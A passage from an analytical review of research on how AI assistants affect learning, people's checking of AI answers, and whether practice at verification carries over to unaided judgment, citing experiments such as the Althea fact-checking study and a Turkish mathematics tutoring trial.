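Differences in time spent could explain some of the conflict between these findings. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who read AI summaries spent less time learning and gave less substantial advice. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's study, chatbot users spent about 46% longer than search users and learned about as much. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, total time was the same in both groups, but students with AI spent 10% less of it drafting and more of it reading and looking for information. An answer may therefore do little harm to learning if people use the time it saves to study the subject. Outside an experiment, though, many people want an answer so that they can stop sooner.

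The kind of effort also matters. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for challenges that make studying feel harder but improve long-term memory. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, lists as examples recalling material from memory, spreading study over time and producing answers oneself. Finding the right web page is difficult too, but that difficulty doesn't obviously help someone remember osmosis. If it did, the students who had to look through textbooks page by page should have gained more from it.

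In the three studies where students learned as much or more with AI on unfamiliar subjects, they had to take notes or write an essay, and had reason to expect questions afterward. Yang, Shin and colleagues had students write down each question and then answer it, whichever source they were using. Such tasks may have protected students from the passive reading that educators worry about. Melumad and Yun's participants also had to write something, but they had no financial reason to do it well. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer told Science News Explores that how well an AI tool works depends on how people use it, and that people don't naturally use it as well as they might.

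Better students may be more likely to use an AI assistant well. Yang, Shin and colleagues watched recordings of eight students with high grades and seven with low grades using ChatGPT. The students with high grades spent more time reading replies closely and going back to them, while those with low grades mostly skimmed, and copied and pasted more often. Both groups had the same assistant, so the difference came from the students, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

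Older models probably don't explain the losses, because the oldest model in the table helped students learn about osmosis. Newer models may make the problem worse if their answers are so complete that people see no reason to ask anything else. The topic also matters, since osmosis has a standard explanation that an assistant can give very well, while good gardening advice depends on the garden.

The short delays are a more serious weakness. Memory for the textbook material held up better over two weeks, so a longer study might have found an advantage for textbooks. It might also have found that people forget most of what they learn in 40 minutes from any source.

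### Which goals suffer

People lose little learning when an assistant gives them a single fact directly. A person who wants to know the height of Mt. Fuji doesn't need to understand how surveyors measured it, and Hardwig's argument applies as long as the source is reliable. People who want to learn the main ideas of a well-established subject can also do well with an assistant, at least if they take notes and ask about what confuses them. Testing whether they can later perform a skill without the assistant requires different experiments.

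The losses appear mainly when people have to go beyond the answer. Melumad and Yun found them when people had to write their own advice, and Mittal and colleagues found them when people had to interpret a real label or compare foods that ChatGPT had said little about. The evidence on advice is much stronger than the evidence on labels, which comes from 35 people. A group may also lose variety in its ideas without any member noticing. If ten people bring similar advice to a community garden, each may have learned enough to grow tomatoes, but together they have fewer ideas to choose from.

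These experiments mostly compared answers with lists of links, so they provide little evidence about guided investigation. The closest thing to guidance was in the *Search+Chat* panel, which suggested related concepts, such as "concentration gradient", that students could click to explore. Thirteen of the 20 students clicked at least one, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestions from that of the answers beside them.

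## Whether people check the answers they get

What people learn from an answer also depends on whether it is right. If it is wrong, they have to notice the error, which usually takes several steps.

### The steps of checking

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how long a landlord has to return a deposit. The assistant replies that the limit is 30 days and links to a page on the state government's website. The page gives a limit of 14 days, or 30 if the landlord deducts money for damage. To catch the mistake, the tenant has to:

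1. suspect that the answer could be wrong
2. open the source
3. find the passage about deadlines
4. compare it with the answer, and see that the 30 days apply only to some landlords
5. revise what they believed or planned to do

The tenant will miss the mistake if any step fails. If they had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the five steps, they would catch it only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

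*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI errors, similarly distinguishes between skepticism (recognizing that a response may need checking), verification and reliance. It also separates attempts at verification from successful ones. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly. Researchers therefore often know that people accepted a wrong answer, but not which step failed.

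People often don't suspect an error because wrong answers rarely look wrong. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that in tests by the group Common Sense, Google's AI search features gave correct and incorrect answers with similar confidence. A tenant who needs to ask about the deposit doesn't know the law well enough to notice the mistake.

Opening a source takes time, and sometimes the link is bad. Fortune (2025) describes a Columbia University study in which AI search tools fabricated links and cited copies of news articles.

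Finding the passage that supports an answer can be hard because a link usually leads to a whole page. In *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), an expert testing an AI search tool said a statement was true but didn't seem to be in the source. Someone who knew less about the subject would find it hard to tell whether the passage was missing or they had overlooked it.

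A reader who compares an answer with its source can miss an error even when the passage is on the screen. The tenant's page contains the words "30 days", so a quick look would seem to confirm the answer. Several sources that agree can also mislead a reader if they are copies of each other. Venkit and colleagues show an answer from the search tool Perplexity with eight sources, many of them duplicates.

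Some people have doubts but don't act on them. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Liu and others in which 77 people worked with an assistant that gave them some plausible misinformation. Those who relied on the assistant too much often copied whole paragraphs and failed to read the task properly. They also accepted misinformation after hesitating over it.

### How often there is something to find

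An AI model that lacks the information to answer a question can decline to answer or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. Three weeks earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the firm had reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

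The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is the share of questions it answered wrongly out of those it did not answer correctly, so the share of all its answers that are wrong is lower. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If one answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, it will give about 24 wrong answers, or 29% of all the answers it gives. A model that answers only 4% of them wrongly will give about 2 wrong answers, or 3%. In practice the models also differ in factual knowledge, on which GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second. The test questions are also harder than those most people ask, since Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models.

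AI search tools reduce the need to guess by drawing on web pages, but what they write doesn't always match those pages. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April. They divided the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support, a result Petrova (2026) reported in November in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of claims, and the text that the researchers could retrieve didn't address another 7.0%.

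The true rate may be somewhat lower. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from sites such as Reddit and YouTube and could read only the openings of a few paywalled pages, so they may have counted some supported claims as unsupported. They also found that claims citing more credible sources were about as likely to be unsupported as those citing less credible ones. So if the assistant gives the tenant a link to a government website, the link is little evidence that the assistant has reported the page correctly.

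If each claim has a one in nine chance of lacking support, an overview with ten claims has a 69% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, if the claims are independent. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain overviews, which would lower that figure. The AI company Oumi found unsupported facts in about half of the AI Overviews it analyzed.

An AI's answer can be correct even when its linked sources don't confirm it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes how Oumi, working for the New York Times, analyzed 4,326 searches. Overviews were correct 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. But the linked sources did not confirm 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3, so the answers became more accurate but harder to check. Google said the study had "serious holes".

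Judging by these figures, people who open the sources will often learn little about whether the answer is right. Out of 100 overviews with Gemini 3, 91 would be correct, but the linked sources would not confirm about 51 of those. Even if the sources supported none of the 9 wrong overviews, only 9 of the roughly 60 unconfirmed overviews would be wrong. If people keep finding that unconfirmed answers were right, they have a reason to stop checking.

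Checking helps most when an AI overview is wrong but the link directly below it has the correct information, a case TechSpot describes. Sometimes an accurate overview cites a page with inaccurate information, and a careful reader who trusts the page could then replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### What people say they do and what they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The researchers came from Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that runs public service campaigns. Seventy percent of all respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

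The survey also asked people to describe in their own words whether they checked generative AI's output, and 890 gave usable answers. Of these, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never checked. Those who said they checked at least sometimes made up about 45% of the whole sample, which included many people who didn't use generative AI.

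Many people checked because they had seen the tools make mistakes or because the task was important. About 11% said they checked if something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot. People who didn't check often said they trusted the tool, sometimes because they had checked it at first and found it reliable. Others thought checking defeated the purpose of using AI. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

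Observed behavior suggests people check less than the 75% might imply. Venkit and colleagues watched 21 people with technical expertise use Google and one of three AI search tools (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). The participants asked questions from their own fields and questions on debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist. They opened an average of 3.8 sources per question with Google, while the averages for the AI tools ranged from 0.8 to 1.3, even though the researchers had encouraged them to click on links.

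The comparison exaggerates the difference in checking, because people who use Google have to open a page to get most answers. The number of sources people open after an AI tool has answered is a better measure of checking, and it was about one. The tools also gave people fewer sources to open, since they displayed an average of 4.3 and cited only 3.0. All 21 experts found a citation that didn't support the statement beside it, but one admitted to usually noticing that there was a source without verifying it. Fourteen complained that checking was extra work, and one said they would rather have gone straight to the website.

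On debated topics, people also checked less when the question favored their own view, opening an average of 0.5 sources, compared with 1.7 when the question went against their view. The tools' answers often supported whichever side the question favored, so people checked least when the answer was likely to confirm what they already thought. The sample was small and the tools have changed since, but this tendency comes from the people, so better tools won't necessarily remove it.

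Most other evidence about behavior concerns clicks. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Random assignment makes this better evidence that summaries reduce clicks than the earlier observational comparisons. Few participants in Melumad and Yun's experiment opened ChatGPT's links.

The survey and the observations can both be accurate, because someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say they check sometimes. People can also check without opening a cited source. About a quarter of those who gave Kelley and colleagues usable answers said they compared the output with other sources, often through a search engine. But the survey can't show how many answers people check or whether they find the errors.

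Even people with strong reasons to check AI answers sometimes don't. Courts have punished lawyers for filing documents that cited cases an AI had invented. A public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite had recorded 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by May 2026. The database doesn't count filings that used AI without such errors, so we can't calculate an error rate from it.

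### Sources, passages and explanations

An assistant could make checking easier by finding the relevant passage for the user, or by explaining why its answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these two aids in an experiment with 162 people. Each person judged whether an AI had correctly answered questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what its main finding was. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong but plausible.

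One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer without the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers that people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
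| Correct answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two rows of estimates are calculated from the rates of acceptance and correct judgment, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. They show why the overall accuracy is misleading. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many judgments they got right, but people who read explanations apparently accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was similar because they also accepted nearly all the correct ones. They were about as confident in their judgments as everyone else.

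Irons and colleagues relate this to earlier research on automation, which found that people notice fewer errors when a machine recommends a decision than when it only gathers information. The paragraphs were a small example of guided investigation because they provided evidence and left the decision to the person, while the explanations gave a verdict. People trusted the explanations no more than the paragraphs or the article, but they trusted the answers more when an explanation came with them.

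Explanations might help people more in everyday use than they did in this experiment. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. Participants therefore had good reason to expect an honest second opinion, and an AI that tried to find errors might have helped them more. They were also members of the public with little at stake, and a professional who is responsible for the data might read more skeptically.

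The best aid also depends on how common errors are. If only 9% of the answers had been wrong, and people had still accepted correct and wrong answers at the rates they did in the study, about 93% of judgments would have been right with explanations, 89% with the full article and 84% with the paragraphs. People with explanations would have scored highest while still missing most of the errors. Missing them could be fine for trivia but not for the dose of a medicine, so an average score isn't enough to choose between the aids.

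When an answer listed or summarized several points, people judged it more accurately with the full article than with the explanation. For short answers, such as a location, the aids made no clear difference to accuracy. This analysis was exploratory, but the result is plausible because three paragraphs or a short explanation can leave out part of what a summary has to cover. Answers that combine several points may therefore be the hardest kind to check with a quick aid.

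Blanchard and colleagues describe a larger experiment, by Kim and others, with a similar result. Explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and ask fewer follow-up questions. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and inconsistencies within a wrong explanation helped people reject it. The reviewers suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may just make it feel complete.

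The same trade-off appears when people use AI search to decide what to buy. Spatharioti and colleagues had people choose between cars using either ordinary search or a search tool based on a language model, which sometimes gave incorrect product information. People worked faster with the AI tool but relied too much on its wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues report that people found the AI search more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions, so a company that judged the tool by customer satisfaction would have missed the problem.

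### Warnings and other prompts

Many companies put a general warning beside an assistant's answers. Such a warning can only help people suspect an error, and it does so weakly because it applies equally to every answer. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which medical students saw either the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" or no warning. The message did not change how much the students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another experiment, people became more skeptical of AI in general after researchers discredited it as a source, but specific pieces of AI misinformation influenced them just as much.

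Warnings may also tell people little that they don't already know. Respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes but liked instructions to verify the results. Some wanted to know how to do that.

A warning can also make people reject more answers without making them better at choosing which ones to reject. Bo and others gave 400 people AI advice on logic puzzles and numerical estimates, and tested three ways to reduce overreliance: adding a disclaimer, highlighting the words where the AI's confidence was low, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. In Blanchard and colleagues' summary, all three reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but they generally didn't help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Some people became more confident after making the wrong choice. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying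 questions instead led people to accept more replies, both right and wrong.

More specific information seems to work better. In all three kinds of task that Cabrera and others studied, people noticed more of an AI's mistakes when they had read descriptions of when it tended to fail. The tenant would know what to look for on the state's page after reading that an assistant often misses exceptions to legal deadlines, but not after reading that "AI can make mistakes." However, a company has to know where its assistant fails to write such a note, and the note goes out of date when the model changes.

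### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

People who can't check an answer can still decline to rely on it and admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how access to an AI affects this choice. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let people decline to answer.

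The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the first four experiments, people in the AI groups could choose whether to ask for its advice on each question. In the last, the advice appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results. In three of the experiments, some people were paid 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer.

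| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
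| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment, and whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people with the AI averaged 75.9 and people without it averaged 29.6.

People were more careful when they could lose money, but still not careful enough. They asked for advice slightly less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and gave more correct answers. In the last two experiments, people with AI declined more often when money was at stake, but still far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no clear sign of this.

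The payment rule adds 10 cents for a right answer and deducts 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering makes sense only if a person thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 when money was at stake. If that reflects how likely they thought they were to be right, answering was sensible given what they believed. But they were right only 17% of the time, so under that rule they would have lost about 38 cents each over the six questions. People without AI would have lost about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. The main problem was misplaced confidence, which a larger penalty might not fix unless it also led people to check.

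Because the AI's advice was wrong, the experiments can separate the effect of having an answer from the effect of having a good one. If the AI had been right, fewer "I don't know" replies would have meant that more people knew the answer. With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with AI got 9.2%. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, some people with AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than only using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

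People have to decide whether to trust a source before they know whether it is right, so Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they also argue that the result can't be "sensible delegation to a reliable tool". Someone whose assistant usually answers questions about films correctly has a good reason to believe it about *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. A person who deferred to one of those models might well have scored higher than someone working alone.

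For the same reason, the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% doesn't estimate how AI affects accuracy in everyday use, and the researchers don't claim it does. They also didn't record whether people looked for the answer elsewhere, so the experiments can't show how many tried to check. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right. That case matters more for current assistants, because people then have better reasons to accept an answer and fewer chances to learn which ones to doubt.

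## Whether practice at checking carries over to unaided work

People may check AI answers poorly because they have had little practice. Guided investigation could give them that practice by taking them through the steps of checking. If it works, they should get better at judging claims without the assistant.

To find out whether practice at checking carries over to unaided work, researchers have to test people after the AI's help has ended. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes what a good test needs. People should judge claims without AI and after a delay, and the claims should be new, because people may remember the answers to old ones. Researchers should also compare these people with others who practiced without AI and others who didn't practice at all.

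To measure how using an assistant affects later unaided work, a study needs to compare the assistant's users with people who practiced alone and with people who did neither. Suppose the users score 60%, those who practiced alone score 75%, and those who did neither score 60%. The assistant hasn't damaged its users' judgment, but they have missed what they could have learned from practice. Without the group that did neither, the 15-point gap could look like damage.

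### The Althea experiment

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, came close to this design. They built an AI system called Althea for checking claims, and had 961 US adults judge whether claims were supported, refuted or short of evidence. One true claim was that the language app Duolingo had apologized for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson. People were in one of four groups:

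- The verdict group saw Althea's verdict, with a summary of the evidence and its sources.
- The guided group chose among ways to investigate, such as looking into the source or reading arguments on both sides, and Althea asked what they thought as they went along.
- The self-search group got only the claim and its source, and checked it however they normally would.
- The news group read unrelated news and did no checking.

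About ten days later, those who returned judged five claims that no group had seen before, this time without Althea.

| | Verdict | Guided exploration | Self-search | Unrelated news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct immediately afterward | 84.0% | 83.5% | 73.2% | 59.1% |
| Correct on new claims ten days later | 60.8% | 58.7% | 77.1% | 61.4% |
| People who returned | 70.6% | 74.5% | 45.8% | 67.3% |

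Althea helped people a great deal while they were using it. But on new claims, both Althea groups did only about as well as people who had just read the news, and the self-search group did much better.

Since the Althea groups did no worse than the news group, the experiment doesn't show that Althea harmed anyone's judgment. People also remembered some of what they had learned from it. Everyone except the self-search group rejudged five claims from the first session. The verdict group's score on these fell from 85.2% to 57.5%, the guided group's from 84.1% to 58.3%, and the news group's from 58.2% to 49.3%. Althea's users were therefore still 8 or 9 points ahead of the news group on claims they had checked with its help, but not on other claims.

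### Why guided exploration did no better than a verdict

This result is awkward for guided investigation because the guided group did more of the checking. They used an average of 4.0 of the five checking strategies the researchers counted, compared with 3.1 in the verdict group, and they still used more at the follow-up. But people who had used more strategies were no more accurate ten days later.

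One likely reason is that the guided group still got answers. One of Althea's strategies was to look for a professional fact-check. In an example conversation, someone in the guided group asks for fact-checks of the Duolingo claim, and Althea supplies a "True" rating from the fact-checking website Snopes. Althea also gave its own interpretation of the evidence. A person could complete every step and still take the conclusion from somebody else. The verdict group could also choose to use the same strategies, so both groups got a mixture of answers and guidance.

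Althea also gave full help in one session and none in the next. Teachers who want a learner to become independent usually show them the procedure, help them carry it out, and then gradually help less, which educators call fading. Churina and colleagues call their follow-up a "fading test", but the experiment doesn't test this gradual approach, which Eckel recommended to librarians. Churina and colleagues suggest that future versions could space out the practice and have people work out the verdict again for themselves.

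The follow-up may also have been the wrong test for this skill. People judged the new claims without any tool, so those who had learned to look up a publisher or find a fact-check couldn't do either and could only consider how plausible each claim sounded. Trattner points out that tests with and without ordinary web search measure different abilities, and for checking, the test with search is closer to real life.

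The study could also have missed a modest benefit by chance. Judging by the reported statistics, the guided group's true score on new claims was probably between 10 points below the verdict group's and 6 points above it, so this kind of guidance is unlikely to have a large advantage.

### How far to trust the self-search result

The self-search group's 77.1% is weaker evidence for practicing without AI than it appears, because the group isn't fairly comparable to the other three. The researchers randomly assigned people to those three groups and recruited the self-search group later. The groups were similar in age, gender, education and party, but could have differed in other ways. Some of the claims were recent rumors, and people who joined later had more time to hear that a rumor was false. The self-search group also judged only five claims at the follow-up, while the others judged ten.

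The larger problem is that only 147 of the 321 people in the self-search group returned. Dropout alone could produce a gap like this. If 50 careful people would get 80% of new claims right and 50 careless people would get 40% right, the whole group would average 60%. If 43 of the careful people but only 3 of the careless ones returned, those who returned would average about 77%, even if nobody had learned anything.

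The real dropout was probably less lopsided. In the first session, people who later returned averaged 75.8% and those who didn't averaged 71.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The self-search group's lead would disappear only if the people who left would have averaged between 43% and 48% on the new claims, roughly 30 points below those who stayed. But a first-session score may not measure the diligence that brings someone back for a tedious task. Participants rated the self-search follow-up 3.5 out of 5, lower than any other session, and those who returned had somewhat more education and income than those who didn't.

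Churina and colleagues also tried a harsher correction. They removed about the top third of the self-search group's scores, in case the group's extra dropouts would all have scored poorly. The remaining people averaged 63% to 67%, 4 or 5 points above the other groups, and the lead was no longer statistically significant. This shows that most of the original lead depends on who returned, but the correction is deliberately severe, so it doesn't prove that the lead was false.

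The self-search group's scores are also oddly steady. Those who returned scored 75.8% when they could search the web and 77.1% when, according to the researchers, they had no tools. They may have become very good at judging claims, or some may have kept searching in other tabs. Churina and colleagues didn't log which sources this group used.

The group may also have used AI while practicing, since the instructions invited people to use any websites or tools they normally would. In separate interviews for the same project, people who had to check a claim without Althea often turned to a chatbot.

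### Practice with an AI that argues

*Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that tries to talk people out of their mistakes. Eighty people judged whether news images and their headlines were real or fake. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% when they discussed the items with the AI, then returned to 60% on new items without it.

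The same team followed 67 people for a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). Each person had three sessions, two weeks apart. They judged four items alone, discussed those items with an AI that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items without the AI.

Talking to the AI raised accuracy by an average of 21 points, but people didn't get better at judging items on their own. Accuracy at the start of a session was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on the new items at the end of a session fell by 15.3 points over the same period, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes.

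The fall is hard to interpret because, as Trattner notes, the study had no group that practiced without AI. People may have come to depend on the AI, or been tired or bored by the end of their third 40-minute session. Rani and colleagues mention dependency and fatigue. The fall had partly reversed by the start of the next session. The study is therefore better evidence that the conversations taught no lasting skill than that they destroyed a skill people already had.

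The researchers also looked at what the AI did in each conversation. Before talking to the AI, people had tended to be more accurate in cases where it went on to ask guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46) and less accurate where it gave away the answer at the start (−0.31). The AI had instructions to persuade people who were wrong and reinforce those who were right, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. The correlations could also mean that people learn from guiding questions but not from being given the answer.

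### Answers and hints in mathematics

The clearest comparison of answers with guidance is a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). It covered about 15% of one semester's mathematics curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practiced on a set of problems and took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

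The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others also had a chat interface much like ChatGPT, which would give them answers. A third group had a tutor that ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints instead of full solutions. Teachers had also given this tutor the correct solutions and common mistakes.

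| Average grade | Books and notes | Chat that gave answers | Tutor that gave hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The students who could get answers did better in practice than those with only books, but worse on the exam, by 17% of the usual grade. The students with hints did by far the best in practice, and about as well on the exam as those with only books. The experiment was large enough to rule out much of a gain or loss on the exam from the hints.

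The chat's wrong answers probably weren't the main cause of the harm. The chat was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers, but an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students mostly did no worse on the exam when the chat tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", which suggests that many of them skipped the work. If so, a more accurate model wouldn't solve the problem, and could make it easier to skip even more of it.

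The students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those who had used the chat didn't think they had learned less, and those with hints thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have otherwise. Because the hints and the teachers' solutions came together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It also can't show how long the effects lasted, because the exam came immediately after the practice.

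### Learning to find errors in code

People who use AI to write programs have to notice when the code is wrong. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without using AI.

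The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of about 15 percentage points, and didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill they would most need when checking AI-written code. The developers without AI had more practice at this because they had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four people had the AI write all of their code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked the AI to fix or verify their code, so it did much of the checking for them, and they averaged 24%. Seven people who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as the developers without AI. Two people who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%.

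These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the seven who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. Because access to the assistant was randomly assigned, the study shows that access reduced learning in this setting, but not that using the assistant differently would have prevented the loss.

### When searching makes people believe false news

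If practice without AI means searching the web, it matters whether searching helps. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with and without a request to search online for more information. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles.

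| Experiment | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, but months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, with articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, with recorded searches | +10.7 | +15 |

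Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article false changed their rating to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one true changed it to false.

Searching often increased belief in true articles too. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so people became more trusting without getting worse at telling true from false. In the other three, belief in false articles rose more. The evidence that searching makes people more likely to believe an article is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse at telling true articles from false ones.

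The recorded searches suggest that people go wrong when they reuse an article's own wording. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches for a famine without the word "engineered" returned no unreliable results, while 63% of those with the word returned at least one. Reliable outlets rarely use such a phrase, so searching for it leads people to sites that repeat the story. About 9% of searches were an article's exact headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned an unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches.

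People also word their searches to fit what they expect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research by Leung and Urminsky in which people tended to search for terms like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The results then seem to confirm what they already suspected.

Searching can help people judge information. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching for more information. In the first session of the Althea experiment, the self-search group did better than the news group. Nearly all of Althea's claims already had a published fact-check, whereas Aslett and colleagues mostly used articles only a few days old. But belief in false articles also rose in their experiment that took place months later, so timing can't fully explain the different results.

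### Lateral reading

How people search may matter more than whether they search. Professional fact-checkers use a method called lateral reading. When they reach an unfamiliar page, they leave it and look up its publisher in other sources, rather than studying the page closely to decide whether it looks trustworthy. A lateral reader who saw the famine article would look up the website that published it, and so would be less likely to search for the phrase that leads to similar articles.

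Churina and colleagues cite studies in which teaching lateral reading improved both people's strategies and their accuracy, though learners still relied on weak signs of credibility afterward. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* compares 136 students in a civics course who received the instruction with 94 who did not. Students who had the lessons said they looked into who publishes a website more often than before (from 3.01 to 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5). The other students changed less (from 2.76 to 2.97). How often students said they checked information against another source hardly changed in either group. These results are self-reported and may not match what students actually do.

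Brief advice may also help. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* tested a pop-up that recommended lateral reading and "click restraint", or looking over the search results before opening one. The study found evidence that both techniques help people judge scientific information, especially when they know little about the source. But people could ignore the pop-up, so its effect on how they searched is less certain.

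Lateral reading is easy to practice without an assistant, but an assistant could also prompt it. It could ask the user, "Who runs this website?" and suggest searching for the site's name, instead of reporting that the site is unreliable. The user would then practice the step they will need when working without the assistant. None of these experiments tested an assistant that did this.

### What kind of guidance to prefer

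The results support giving help that leaves the important step to the learner. In the mathematics experiment, hints prevented the harm that came with answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help reduced how well they later performed without AI, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. People chose what to ask for, so this is weaker evidence for hints than if hints had been randomly assigned.

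Preventing harm is a modest achievement, though. Students with hints did only as well as those with books, and programmers who asked about concepts did only as well as those without AI. Guided exploration with Althea left people no better at judging new claims than reading the news did. These results are too weak to support an argument that guided investigation builds lasting skill.

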